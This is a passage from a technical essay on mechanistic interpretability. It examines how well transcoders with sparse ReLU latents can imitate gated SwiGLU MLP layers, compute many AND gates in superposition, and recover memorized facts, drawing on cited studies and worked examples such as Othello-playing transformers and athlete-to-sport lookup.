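An identity used by Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, makes the product explicit. They want to recover a layer's weights from its outputs, and for this they split SiLU(g) into g/2 + (g/2) tanh(g/2). The neuron's activation is then

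a = gu/2 + (gu/2) tanh(g/2)

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1. Half of the product is always there, and the second term doubles it when g is large and positive and cancels it when g is very negative. Reversing the input changes the sign of both g and u, which leaves gu as it was and flips the tanh term. The average of a neuron's responses to v and −v is therefore exactly gu/2, with no approximation. (A bilinear layer drops the SiLU and keeps only the plain product.)

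The second derivatives also differ from a transcoder's, which are zero except where a latent switches on or off. In Shi and Fu's formula, a gated neuron's matrix of second derivatives has rank at most two and depends on both w_gate and w_up. When g is large, the gate's curvature approaches zero and only the mixed term of the product remains. If w_gate and w_up are perpendicular and equal in length, the activation then curves upwards along w_gate + w_up and downwards along w_gate − w_up. These directions correspond to the two squares described earlier, with g and u in place of x and y.

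### The two preferred directions

The sum and difference also tell us which inputs make a neuron respond most strongly. For large positive g, where a is close to gu, the gradient of the activation is

∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up

The gradient of a with respect to v gives the direction in which a small change to v increases a fastest. This direction changes with g and u, whereas a latent's encoder vector is fixed. However, it is roughly constant in two cases. If g and u are both positive and about equal, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate. If g is positive and u is about −g, it points along w_up − w_gate.

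Shabalin and Piotrowski call these the neuron's two effective encoders. They treat each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. The positive unit writes w_down to the output and the negative unit writes −w_down.

The second direction, up minus gate, is the gradient of a. Since a is negative in this case, moving along that direction brings the activation back towards zero. A ReLU latent with encoder w_up − w_gate would be inactive here, because u − g is negative. To be active when the neuron is strongly negative, a latent needs the encoder w_gate − w_up and the decoder −w_down. The latent's contribution to the Jacobian is the outer product of decoder and encoder, so the two minus signs cancel and the contribution agrees with the gradient.

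Why should g and u be about equal in size when the neuron fires strongly? Normalization gives the inputs of the layer similar lengths. If w_gate and w_up are at right angles and equally long, an input of fixed length that loads more on one of them has to load less on the other, and the product is largest when the two readings match. (If the lengths of w_gate and w_up differ, the input that maximizes the product lies along their sum after both are scaled to the same length.)

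Measurements broadly match this account. In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the gate and up vectors were approximately orthogonal. Strong activations mostly had a positive gate, and u was positive about as often as it was negative. They also averaged the gradient over the strong activations of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the averages roughly followed the two predicted directions.

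A latent can be useful even when the readings g and u are not closely matched. If w_gate and w_up are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between the true gradient and w_gate + w_up is (g + u) / √(2(g² + u²)). This is 1 when the readings are equal, 0.89 when one is three times the other, and 0.71 when u is zero.

This tolerance makes it harder to identify what a trained latent reads. Shabalin and Piotrowski count an encoder as matching a neuron if its cosine with an effective encoder exceeds 0.6 or 0.7, and they also require the decoders to match. An encoder that read only the gate vector, or only the up vector, would also have a cosine of about 0.71 with their sum. Meeting the criterion is therefore good evidence that a latent belongs to a particular neuron, but weaker evidence that it reads the two vectors equally.

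### What an aligned latent gets right and wrong

Consider a SwiGLU neuron that often fires at around g = u = 4, where its activation is close to 16. The tangent plane of gu at that point is 4(g + u − 4), so a sensible pair of latents for this neuron would be

- 4 ReLU(g + u − 4), which stands in for positive activations
- −4 ReLU(g − u − 4), which stands in for negative ones

The table compares their sum with the neuron.

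| g | u | Neuron | First latent | Second latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15.7 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 14.9 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | −4 | −15.7 | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| −4 | −4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 64.0 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The latents perform best in the first four rows. They are accurate near the point where the neuron usually fires, distinguish the two signs, and stay off when the gate is closed.

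Trained latents seem to behave like this too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its matching latent is active. They measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the latent is active than on one where it is inactive. (They reversed the ranking for latents that match a neuron's negative side.) The median AUC was at least 0.977. But the latents they matched to neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were active only about a third as often as the neurons, so they covered only part of each neuron's range.

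The fifth row shows the effect of quadratic growth. When both readings double, the product quadruples, from 16 to 64, while the latent only reaches 48. Yang and colleagues use this difference to argue that a GELU unit can never exactly equal a SwiGLU unit, since a GELU unit grows only linearly as its input is scaled up. The argument extends to whole transcoders, because the output of a layer with finitely many ReLU latents also grows at most linearly. No transcoder of any width can therefore match a SwiGLU layer over arbitrarily large inputs. In a language model, normalization keeps the inputs bounded, so this limit does not apply, but the latent is still too weak on the strongest activations unless the transcoder adds more latents to steepen the slope.

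At g = u = 2, the neuron contributes 3.5 and the latents contribute nothing. Such weak activations are common. Liu and colleagues found that the hidden activations in layer 8 of Qwen3 8B are sharply concentrated around zero, with a distribution close to Laplace. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar shape in Gemma 3 4B.

Most of these activations seem to be expendable. Liu and colleagues kept only the 30 percent of hidden units with the largest activations on each token, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by less than 3 percent in most of the models they tested. But in Qwen3 8B, which has 12,288 neurons per layer, 30 percent would still be about 3,700 active units, compared with a few dozen in a typical transcoder. The experiment shows that the weakest activations matter little, but it doesn't show what would happen if only the top 50 were kept.

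In the last two rows, either the gate g or u is strong and the other is zero, so the neuron's activation is zero. When g is strong and u is zero, both latents are active and cancel, so the output is correct, but an analyst sees two active latents where the neuron is inactive. When u is strong and g is zero, only the first latent is active, and it adds 16 to an output that should be zero. More latents could correct this, with the usual increase in width and L0.

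Oldfield and colleagues' description of gated layers helps explain these errors. They show that the hidden units form a mixture of rank-1 linear maps, in which the gate determines how strongly to apply each map. A gated neuron can increase the strength of its map gradually from zero to any level. A transcoder latent also contributes a rank-1 map to the Jacobian, but only at full strength or not at all. To imitate a gradual increase, the transcoder has to combine latents that activate one after another, like the hinges used to approximate a square.

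At up to six latents per product, a transcoder with 47 active latents could copy only about eight products to an accuracy of 0.01 on the unit square. With one latent per neuron, it could copy 47 neurons, but only roughly. A trained transcoder doesn't have to copy neurons one by one, and can use its latents for combinations that are common in its data. Still, this difference may explain why, when few latents can be active, training would tend to produce rough copies of many strong activations and leave the curvature of each one in the error term.

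### Are transcoders worse on gated models?

All of this suggests that transcoders should have larger errors on gated MLPs than on ungated ones of similar size. A direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in their MLPs and fit the same transcoder to both. No such experiment appears to have been published, and the existing evidence is indirect.

The best-known hint that gating makes MLPs harder for transcoders to replace comes from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models that also includes one set of transcoders. At the same L0, the transcoders increased the model's prediction loss more than sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 small, which has ungated MLPs. *Gemma Scope* lists gating as one possible reason for the difference but doesn't test it or the others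 it lists: model size, a JumpReLU nonlinearity that may help autoencoders more than transcoders, other training details, and mistakes in either implementation.

Later results make gating look less decisive for that reversal. Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders beat sparse autoencoders on models including two gated ones, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though the skip path and TopK may have helped. The skip transcoders left more variance unexplained on Gemma 2 2B than on the ungated Pythia 160M, as one would expect if gating hurts, but the two models also differ in size, data and almost everything else.

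Other parts of a model's architecture can also affect KL divergence. Gemma 3 transcoders have a higher KL divergence than Llama and Qwen transcoders with a similar L0, although all three model families use gated MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to an extra normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

The most controlled evidence comes from another kind of replacement layer, a mixture of linear maps that Oldfield and colleagues trained to imitate a SwiGLU layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They varied only the form of its dense hidden units. The reconstruction error was almost ten times lower with SwiGLU units than with GELU or ReLU units. For the ungated models, whose original layers use GELU, switching from ReLU to GELU units cut the error by at most half. Part of the SwiGLU units' advantage may come from their additional weight matrix.

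This is strong evidence that multiplication matters for imitating a SwiGLU layer when the replacement has as many hidden units as the original and all of them can be active. It doesn't show how much the lack of multiplication hurts a sparse transcoder. Allowing only 32 active latents could cause so much error that the missing products add little to it, and Oldfield and colleagues did not train a transcoder with gated latents for comparison.

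## AND gates computed inside one layer

A transcoder can compute the AND of two on-or-off features x and y with a single latent, ReLU(x + y − 1), though a product of two graded values takes several. But when a layer computes thousands of ANDs at once, a transcoder with one latent per AND becomes very wide, its latents have to work with noisy inputs, and circuit diagrams drawn from it don't show which latents are ANDs. A layer of ordinary neurons, by contrast, can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons.

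### Every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how few neurons a layer needs to compute ANDs. Its test problem, Universal-AND, has m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them equal to 1 at a time. The outputs are the ANDs of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A layer counts as computing an AND if some fixed weighted sum of its neurons' activations is within ε of the right answer on every allowed input.

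Computing the AND of every pair of inputs with one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. Hänni and colleagues instead let the pairs share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It is active when at least two inputs in its subset are on, but you can't tell from its activation which ones. For any two inputs x and y, averaging the few neurons that read both recovers x AND y, because only a few of those neurons also read any given third input.

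Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each reads each of the 1,000 inputs with probability 0.05. Any two inputs then have about 25 neurons in common. If three inputs are on, the average over the neurons that x and y share comes out as follows:

| Inputs that are on | Output of a shared neuron | Expected average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and one other | 1, or 2 if it also reads the other input | 1.05 | 1 |
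| x and two others | 0, unless it also reads one of the others | 0.10 | 0 |
| three others | 0, unless it reads at least two of them | 0.007 | 0 |

This layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron. The numbers are averages over the random choice of subsets, so some of the 499,500 pairs will do considerably worse.

The general argument goes through the same cases. Let d be the number of neurons, and let each neuron read each input with probability p = (log m)²/√d. A pair of inputs then shares about dp² = (log m)⁴ neurons, which is enough to ensure that every pair shares at least one when m is large. Extra inputs can only raise a neuron's activation, so the average is never too low. The remaining step is to bound how far it can be too high.

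- If x or y is on, or both, a shared neuron is wrong only when it also reads another active input. There are at most s of those, and each reaches a fraction p of the shared neurons. A wrong neuron is off by less than s, so the error is at most about s²p, or s²(log m)²/√d.
- If x and y are both off, a shared neuron is wrong only when it reads two other active inputs. That happens in a fraction of at most about s²p² of the shared neurons, and the error is at most about s³p², or s³(log m)⁴/d.

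Both errors shrink as the layer gets wider. Hänni and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed s, a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every readout within ε of its correct value. This width grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, which grows with the square of m.

That result assumes that each input arrives on its own coordinate. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, as features in a language model are thought to be, Hänni and colleagues' construction needs a width that grows roughly as √m/ε², again up to powers of log m. (Their abstract gives m^(2/3), the exponent in their theorem about deep circuits, where errors would otherwise build up from layer to layer.)

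Such bounds describe behavior as m goes to infinity and give little information about layers of realistic size. For m = 10,000, (log m)⁸ is about 52 million, which is more than the number of pairs. The 10,000-neuron example shows that the idea can work at moderate sizes, but it depends heavily on sparsity. With 20 inputs on instead of three, the expected average for a pair with only one input on rises from 0.10 to 0.95.

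Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer of similar width with random Gaussian weights and no biases can compute these ANDs. To read x AND y from it, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on x and y have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the rest. Because ANDs can be read from a layer that was not trained to compute them, Hänni and colleagues warn that finding a concept with a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) is not strong evidence that the model uses it.

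### A chosen list of pairs

A trained layer would presumably compute only the useful pairs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many neurons a network needs to compute an arbitrary list of m' pairs when both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

Their lower bound comes from counting the possible lists. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the list. Since 10,000 features form 49,995,000 pairs, specifying an ordered list of 10,000 pairs takes about 256,000 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 32,000 weights, and a square matrix with that many entries has about 179 rows. In general, the weights need on the order of m' log m' bits, so the network needs on the order of √(m' log m') neurons. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function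 or on how the network computes its answers. Adler and Shavit use a more careful proof to extend it to networks that make some mistakes.

They also give a construction that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √m' log m' neurons and a fixed number of layers. It makes no errors as long as the number of active inputs stays below a constant. The lower bound also implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs. Merely storing features takes far fewer dimensions, because log m' can be enough to hold m' of them.

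The much smaller width that Hänni and colleagues found for separate inputs is consistent with this, because their outputs are also separate and each has its own readout weights. Those weights contain most of the information that identifies each pair, but Hänni and colleagues don't count them.

Adler and Shavit's method for inputs that take part in only a few ANDs also appears in trained networks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call it feature channel coding in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Each AND has a code, a small set of neurons that all receive both of its inputs and compute ReLU(x + y − 1). In their example, the code for x_3 AND x_6 consists of neurons 4 and 10. Different codes can share neurons, but any two overlap little, so all the neurons in a code are normally active together only when both of its inputs are on.

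Adler and colleagues trained small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on Boolean formulas such as "(x_3 and x_6) or (x_2 and x_4)". They found codes in the weights by checking whether each weight was positive, negative or near zero. As the formulas grew, the codes no longer fit in the available neurons. Accuracy then broke down, and training did not find another method.

If language models compute ANDs this way, a transcoder could describe the computation quite well. All the neurons in a code serve the same function, so one latent per AND would be a fair summary, though it would omit the redundancy and the interference between codes.

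### What training finds when neurons are scarce

Training can also lead to a solution in which no AND has its own small group of neurons. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on the Universal-AND task, which was to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, exactly three of which were on. The inputs were not in superposition. A trained linear readout computed the answers from the activations, and Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with none, one or both inputs on counted equally.

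In the trained networks, each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The values seemed to be assigned to inputs at random. No weight was close to zero, so every neuron depended on every input, and every neuron contributed to every output.

To see how this can produce x AND y, sort the neurons by the signs of their weights on x and y. Ignoring the other inputs, and with a bias of 0.05, their activations are:

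| Neuron's weights on x and y | Neither input on | Only x on | Only y on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Positive on x, negative on y | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative on x, positive on y | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the rows where the two weights have the same sign, subtracts the rows where they differ, and multiplies the result by 4. The third active input adds noise to each neuron, but the readout averages over many neurons. Of 1,000 neurons, about 560 have two positive weights for a given pair of inputs, about 190 are in each of the two mixed-sign groups, and about 60 have two negative weights. Which neurons are in each group depends on the pair.

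Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d in this dense circuit, and to s/(√d (log m)²) in the construction with random subsets. By this estimate, the dense circuit has lower error variance in wide layers with few active inputs. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Training still produced a solution in which pairs share neurons, even when Newgas provided enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

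The contrast with the theory is not very sharp, because Hänni and colleagues' formula for p gives about 0.67 at this size. Their construction would therefore also be dense, although it would still have no negative weights. Newgas also found that freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of readout weights, and that the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The result may therefore mostly reflect what the readout can do. If the inputs are sparse and each neuron responds to a random mixture of them, a linear map with enough weights can extract almost any logical function of two inputs, and this readout had about 10 million weights.

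The solution a network learns depends on how sparse the inputs are. When 10 or more inputs were on, some networks output about 0.4(x + y) for each pair instead of computing ANDs, while others left the first layer close to its random starting weights.

The solution a network learns may also depend on the loss. In a related toy problem, 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that networks trained on this problem compute more functions than they have neurons. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that training on the fourth power of the error, instead of the usual square, seems to produce networks that do. In those networks, each input activates a small set of neurons, which looks more like a code than like Newgas's dense circuit.

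### One latent for every pair

Suppose a layer computed the AND of every pair of 10,000 features. A transcoder with one latent per pair would need 49,995,000 latents. If each encoder and decoder vector had 2,560 entries, as in Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder would have about 256 billion weights for a single layer of a model with about 4 billion. If 20 features were active at a token, 190 latents would have to be active, compared with an L0 of 47 for the transcoder trained on that model. An L0 of 47 is enough to represent every pair among at most 10 active features.

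The transcoder could use fewer latents by sharing them among pairs, as the MLP does with its neurons. But each latent would then respond to many unrelated pairs, and an analyst would have to average over several latents to tell whether a particular AND was true. That would bring back the difficulty with neurons that transcoders were meant to remove.

Interference also adds noise to a latent's readings. If the feature directions are random, a reading of one feature is typically off by about √(k/d), where k features are on and the residual stream has d dimensions. With k = 20 and d = 2,560, this error is about 0.09, and the error in x + y is about 0.13.

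For a latent that computes ReLU(x + y − 1), x + y − 1 should be zero when exactly one of the two features is on, so noise makes it slightly positive about half the time. There are 199,600 such pairs, so roughly 100,000 latents would be active by mistake. A JumpReLU latent can avoid most of these errors by staying off unless x + y exceeds 1.5, which would leave about eight latents wrongly active on a token. With a threshold of 1.6, an average of about 0.2 would be wrongly active, and about 0.2 of the 190 correct ones would be missing. The higher threshold helps because pairs with one feature on outnumber pairs with both on by about a thousand to one.

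Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how many dimensions are needed for all the pairs to come out right. Their model has random feature directions, and each pair has its own threshold unit. When log k is negligible next to log m, the number of dimensions is a constant times k log m. The constant depends on the threshold and on what counts as success:

| | Threshold fixed at 1.5 | Best threshold |
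|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors goes to zero | 16 | 4 |
| The probability of any error goes to zero | 8 | 2 |

Making the expected number of errors small takes more dimensions because the pairs share inputs. If the reading of one feature is much too high, it causes errors in many pairs at once. Such readings can be too rare to affect the probability of an error much but still add a lot to the expected number.

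For 10,000 features with 20 on, log k is too large to ignore, and Li and colleagues' fuller formulas give about 2,700 to 3,900 dimensions. These formulas are also limits for large m, so the numbers are rough, but they are close to the size of real residual streams. Noise alone therefore doesn't seem to rule out one latent per AND, and the number of latents is the bigger obstacle.

### How many pairs does a model use?

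A real model surely computes ANDs for only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so the count above looks much too pessimistic. Most pairs of features have no interesting joint meaning, and many never occur together. Adler and Shavit's bound also limits how many ANDs a layer could compute. If the unknown constant in n²/log n were 1, a layer of 12,288 neurons, as in Qwen3 8B, could compute at most about 16 million chosen ANDs.

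If a layer uses 1 percent of the pairs, chosen without regard to which features occur together, a transcoder needs about 500,000 latents to represent them, and about two of these are active on a typical token. Researchers have already trained larger transcoders. The features in these pairs probably occur together more often than this assumes, so L0 would be higher, but it could still be far below 190.

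This is a good answer to the claim that a transcoder can't compute ANDs, but it doesn't show that a trained transcoder will learn them. If 20 of 10,000 features are on at a time and they occur independently, a given pair is on at about one token in 263,000. A latent for that pair hardly lowers the average error, so a transcoder with limited width reduces error more by using its latents for common patterns. The rare AND then stays in the error term, or the transcoder approximates it by adding the separate effects of the two features, much like the sums that Newgas's networks produced.

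The result about random layers also complicates the count. Some of the ANDs that can be read from an MLP's neurons may be accidents that no later layer uses. If they affect the MLP's output, FVU penalizes a transcoder for missing them, but KL divergence does not. It is still unknown how many ANDs a language model's layer computes for later layers to use.

### What circuit diagrams lose

Even when a transcoder represents an AND correctly, an attribution graph may not show that the computation is an AND. Each edge shows how much an earlier latent contributed to a later unit's total input, but not what the unit does with that input.

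Take three units that each receive x + y. The AND unit outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5. The OR unit outputs 1 if it is above 0.5, and the sum unit outputs half the total. (An OR with a constant output takes two ReLU latents, ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1), but this doesn't affect the point.)

| Unit | Edges from x and y, both on | Output, both on | Output after removing x | Output after removing both |
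|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

On a prompt where both features are on, the three graphs are identical, each with an active node and two incoming edges of equal strength. Removing x and rerunning the model switches off the AND unit, leaves the OR unit unchanged, and halves the sum unit's activation. Someone who read the graph as a list of independent causes would expect the activation to halve in all three cases.

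Removing one input at a time doesn't always reveal which function a unit computes. If a prompt contains all three of a unit's inputs, a unit that needs at least two of them stays on when any one is removed, and so does an OR. Telling them apart requires removing two inputs together, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional input.

Adler and colleagues criticize transcoder circuits more broadly, arguing that they show which features influence which on a specific input, but not the dependence across all inputs, the function being computed, or the mechanism behind it. The first objection is only partly fair, because the direct links between transcoder latents are fixed weights. The function can often be recovered too. A latent's bias and threshold determine whether two inputs of strength 1 are both necessary, and an analyst can look them up even though the circuit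 graph omits them. In practice, a latent may have dozens of inputs of different strengths, and its rule is then closer to "enough of these are on" than to a simple logical formula such as AND.

### Conjunctions in a model that plays Othello

Checking whether a latent represents "A and B" is hard in language, because nobody has a complete list of the facts it might depend on. Board games make this easier. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games of Othello on a 6 × 6 board. In Othello, players place pieces and flip the opponent's pieces that they trap in a line. The model predicted legal moves with 99.62 percent accuracy. Zhang then replaced its MLPs, one layer at a time, with JumpReLU transcoders of 8,192 latents, and accuracy stayed above 99.2 percent.

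To interpret the latents, Zhang described each position by about 700 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a square is occupied or whether a player has already moved there. Zhang then trained a decision tree for each latent to predict from these facts whether the latent was active. Each path through a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, so it is a conjunction of conditions. Zhang scored the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of actual activations that are predicted. A perfect score is 1.

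Some latents turned out to be clear conjunctions:

- A latent in the first layer is active as long as nobody has played on square 27 and nobody has played on square 22. Its tree has an F1 of 1.000.
- One in the next layer marks the endgame. It is active when there are at least 28 pieces on the board and fewer than three legal moves, with an F1 of 0.959.
- A latent in the third layer is active when all four corners are occupied and the left, right and bottom edges are full, with an F1 of 0.993.

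The last of these combines many conditions in one latent, which is no harder in principle than combining two. A latent that sums ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and has a threshold of 9.5 computes the AND of all ten.

Such clean rules become much rarer in later layers:

| Layer | Average L0 | Latents with F1 above 0.99 | Latents with F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
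| 2 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The share above 0.90 rises again in the last layers, but Zhang notes that most of those fits in layer 5 come from deep, complicated trees that people can't really understand. Layer 5 also averages 228 active latents per token (L0) in a model whose residual stream has only 128 entries, so its latent activations are not sparse.

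The later latents may still compute logic despite the decline. Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine many trees, and found that a single tree was adequate for over 70 percent of latents. For another 13 to 20 percent, the list of facts seemed to lack the right concept. Many of the unexplained latents in layer 4 appear to track which pieces a move flips and in which directions. Such a rule could be very long when written with the facts Zhang supplied, even if it would be simple with the right ones.

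The high scores also call for some caution, because Zhang drew balanced samples of active and inactive positions. In layer 0, latents that ever activate do so on about 2.5 percent of positions on average. If a tree wrongly predicted activity on 1 percent of the inactive positions, its F1 on a balanced sample would still be about 0.99, but more than a quarter of its positive predictions in ordinary play would be false.

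Zhang also changed the activations of individual latents and checked whether the predicted moves changed as the latents' rules implied. These interventions are better evidence than correlation, but all six experiments, two of them on sparse autoencoders, used the same 32-move game. The transcoders learned only to preserve the model's predictions, and their loss had no term for matching the MLP's output. A latent that follows "A and B" perfectly is therefore a conjunction in the replacement layer, but the original MLP may predict the same moves by a different mechanism.

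## Lookup tables: memorized facts and tables the replacement invents

A latent that activates on only one input, such as a particular athlete's name or a particular sum, works like a row in a lookup table, matching the input to a stored answer. A transcoder full of such latents may accurately describe its MLP layer, because language models memorize many facts that follow from no rule. The description is very long, though, and reveals little beyond the facts themselves. A transcoder can also become a lookup table when the original layer follows a rule. Its outputs may match the layer's just as well, but it misrepresents the mechanism.

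### Why arbitrary facts have no reusable parts

A sparse dictionary describes a layer compactly if each latent is useful on many inputs, as a latent for Polish surnames is. But tasks like recalling which sport an athlete plays have almost no structure to exploit, according to *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you infer that George Brett played baseball. The only meaningful properties are the parts of the name, the person's identity and the answer.

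Suppose a model has memorized the sports of 1,500 athletes, and three sports are equally common. If names give no hint, the list contains 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits, and no rule makes it shorter. (An addition table for the numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, but one line of instructions reproduces it.) A transcoder with one latent per athlete has far more capacity than this list needs. With a residual stream of 2,560 entries, each latent has 5,120 encoder and decoder weights to store a sport worth 1.6 bits, plus whatever else the layer stores about that person. Only one of these latents has to be active on a name, so the list adds little to L0, but the transcoder must be wide enough to hold all 1,500.

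Could a single latent cover all basketball players? Not if the layer receives a first name and a surname as a plain sum of two vectors. Any linear reading r of such sums satisfies

r(Michael Jordan) + r(Tim Duncan) = r(Michael Duncan) + r(Tim Jordan)

If a latent's readings for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are both above its threshold, the latent must also be active for a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan. The Google DeepMind team makes this argument about neurons, and it applies equally to latents. One latent can cover players who share a surname, but players with different first names and surnames need separate latents if the transcoder is to get every combination right. A mistake about Michael Duncan doesn't raise the training loss if nobody of that name appears in the text, so a transcoder might also use fewer latents by grouping players in meaningless ways.

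### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (December 2023) predates the main work on transcoders but remains one of the most detailed attempts to find out how MLP layers look up facts. It tested Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. For two-token names, it reduced the lookup to a small part of the model. Early attention layers add the first name's vector to the surname's, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear readout recovers the sport. This reduced model named the right sport for 86 percent of athletes in a filtered set.

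The simplest idea they tested was that individual neurons recognize whole names. A neuron would compute an AND of "Michael" and "Jordan" and write out everything the model knows about him, and different names could share neurons. Three results went against this:

- The MLPs depend on one another. When the team replaced what one MLP passes to another with its average, performance dropped, especially for connections that start at layer 2.
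- Different facts about a person rely on different neurons. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and measured how much each neuron contributed to each of them. The contributions were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that contribute most directly to the answer mostly don't compute the AND themselves.

For the last of these, the team measured how much a quantity behaves like an AND. They took its average when both names are present, subtracted its averages when only one is, and added its average when neither is. An AND scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a linear function scores 0, and an OR scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The team compared this score before and after each neuron's nonlinearity. In the median case, only about 23 percent of the final score arose in the neuron itself, so most of it came from earlier layers. The team considered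 this strong evidence, but warned that the experiment was complicated and involved many subjective choices.

Their other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was that the early MLPs scramble each name into a vector nearly orthogonal to those of all other names, even names that share a part, and later MLPs look up the scrambled vector. Scrambling would remove the obstacle in the equation above. The MLPs do break up the sums, and most of their outputs are 60 to 70 percent of the way to losing the linear structure entirely. But pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport in the early layers, and linear classifiers got steadily better at reading the sport from one layer to the next. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, although scrambling should treat both alike. The strong version of the hypothesis is therefore false. The team thought a weaker version might be partly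 true but found it extremely hard to test.

One neuron, in layer 5, did have a recognizable role. It tended to be more active for baseball players, with an AUC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. On ordinary text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

After six or seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up on explaining the lookup at the level of neurons. They recommended treating these layers as a black box that turns names into useful vectors, and studying how later layers use those vectors. Small networks trained to memorize random labels for pairs of integers had been no easier to interpret. However, the team had only 1,500 facts for roughly 50,000 neurons across the five layers, which may have been too little data to reveal a pattern.

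These results are discouraging for transcoders too. If five layers build up an answer in stages, a transcoder for a single layer has to reproduce an intermediate stage that may not correspond to anything a person could name. The team had not tried sparse autoencoders, but guessed that a very wide one might learn a latent for "is Michael Jordan" without revealing how the MLPs compute it. A team member later called the results fairly negative and a reason to pursue other approaches, such as transcoders.

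### Do transcoders recover stored facts?

How trained models store facts is still an open question. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) calls the mechanisms unclear and instead constructs MLPs that store a given set of facts. Such a construction shows one way a layer could hold a table, but a trained layer may do it differently.

The closest thing to a test of transcoders uses bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. Recognizing a bigram is like recognizing a name, because the meaning of "social security" doesn't follow from its parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 bigrams from web text, searched for the latent and the neuron that best detected each one, and looked at the passage on which each chosen unit was most active. The latent was responding to the right bigram in 75.6 percent of cases, while the neuron almost never was.

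Transcoders can thus learn rows for common word pairs that have no neuron of their own. This doesn't show that they recover what the layer has stored about a pair, or that they have rows for rarer items such as minor athletes. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the bigrams that the latents detect.

Another option is to train a language model with sparse layers from the start. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, did this with layers that select a few linear neurons from a large pool for each token. Schug intervened on the selected neurons in a four-layer model trained on children's stories and found that they play a causal part in recalling facts. This approach needs no replacement layer, but the experiment is small and doesn't show how existing models store facts.

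### Adding on a circle

Addition follows a rule, so a layer doesn't need a table of individual sums to add. Lindsey and colleagues found such a table in transcoders, with latents such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", where "mod 10" means that only the last digit counts. They contrast these latents with other researchers' evidence that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can add them.

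The circle of ten digits is one such arrangement. Let θ be 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn, and let the digit a have the position (cos θa, sin θa). The position of the last digit of a + b is then

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

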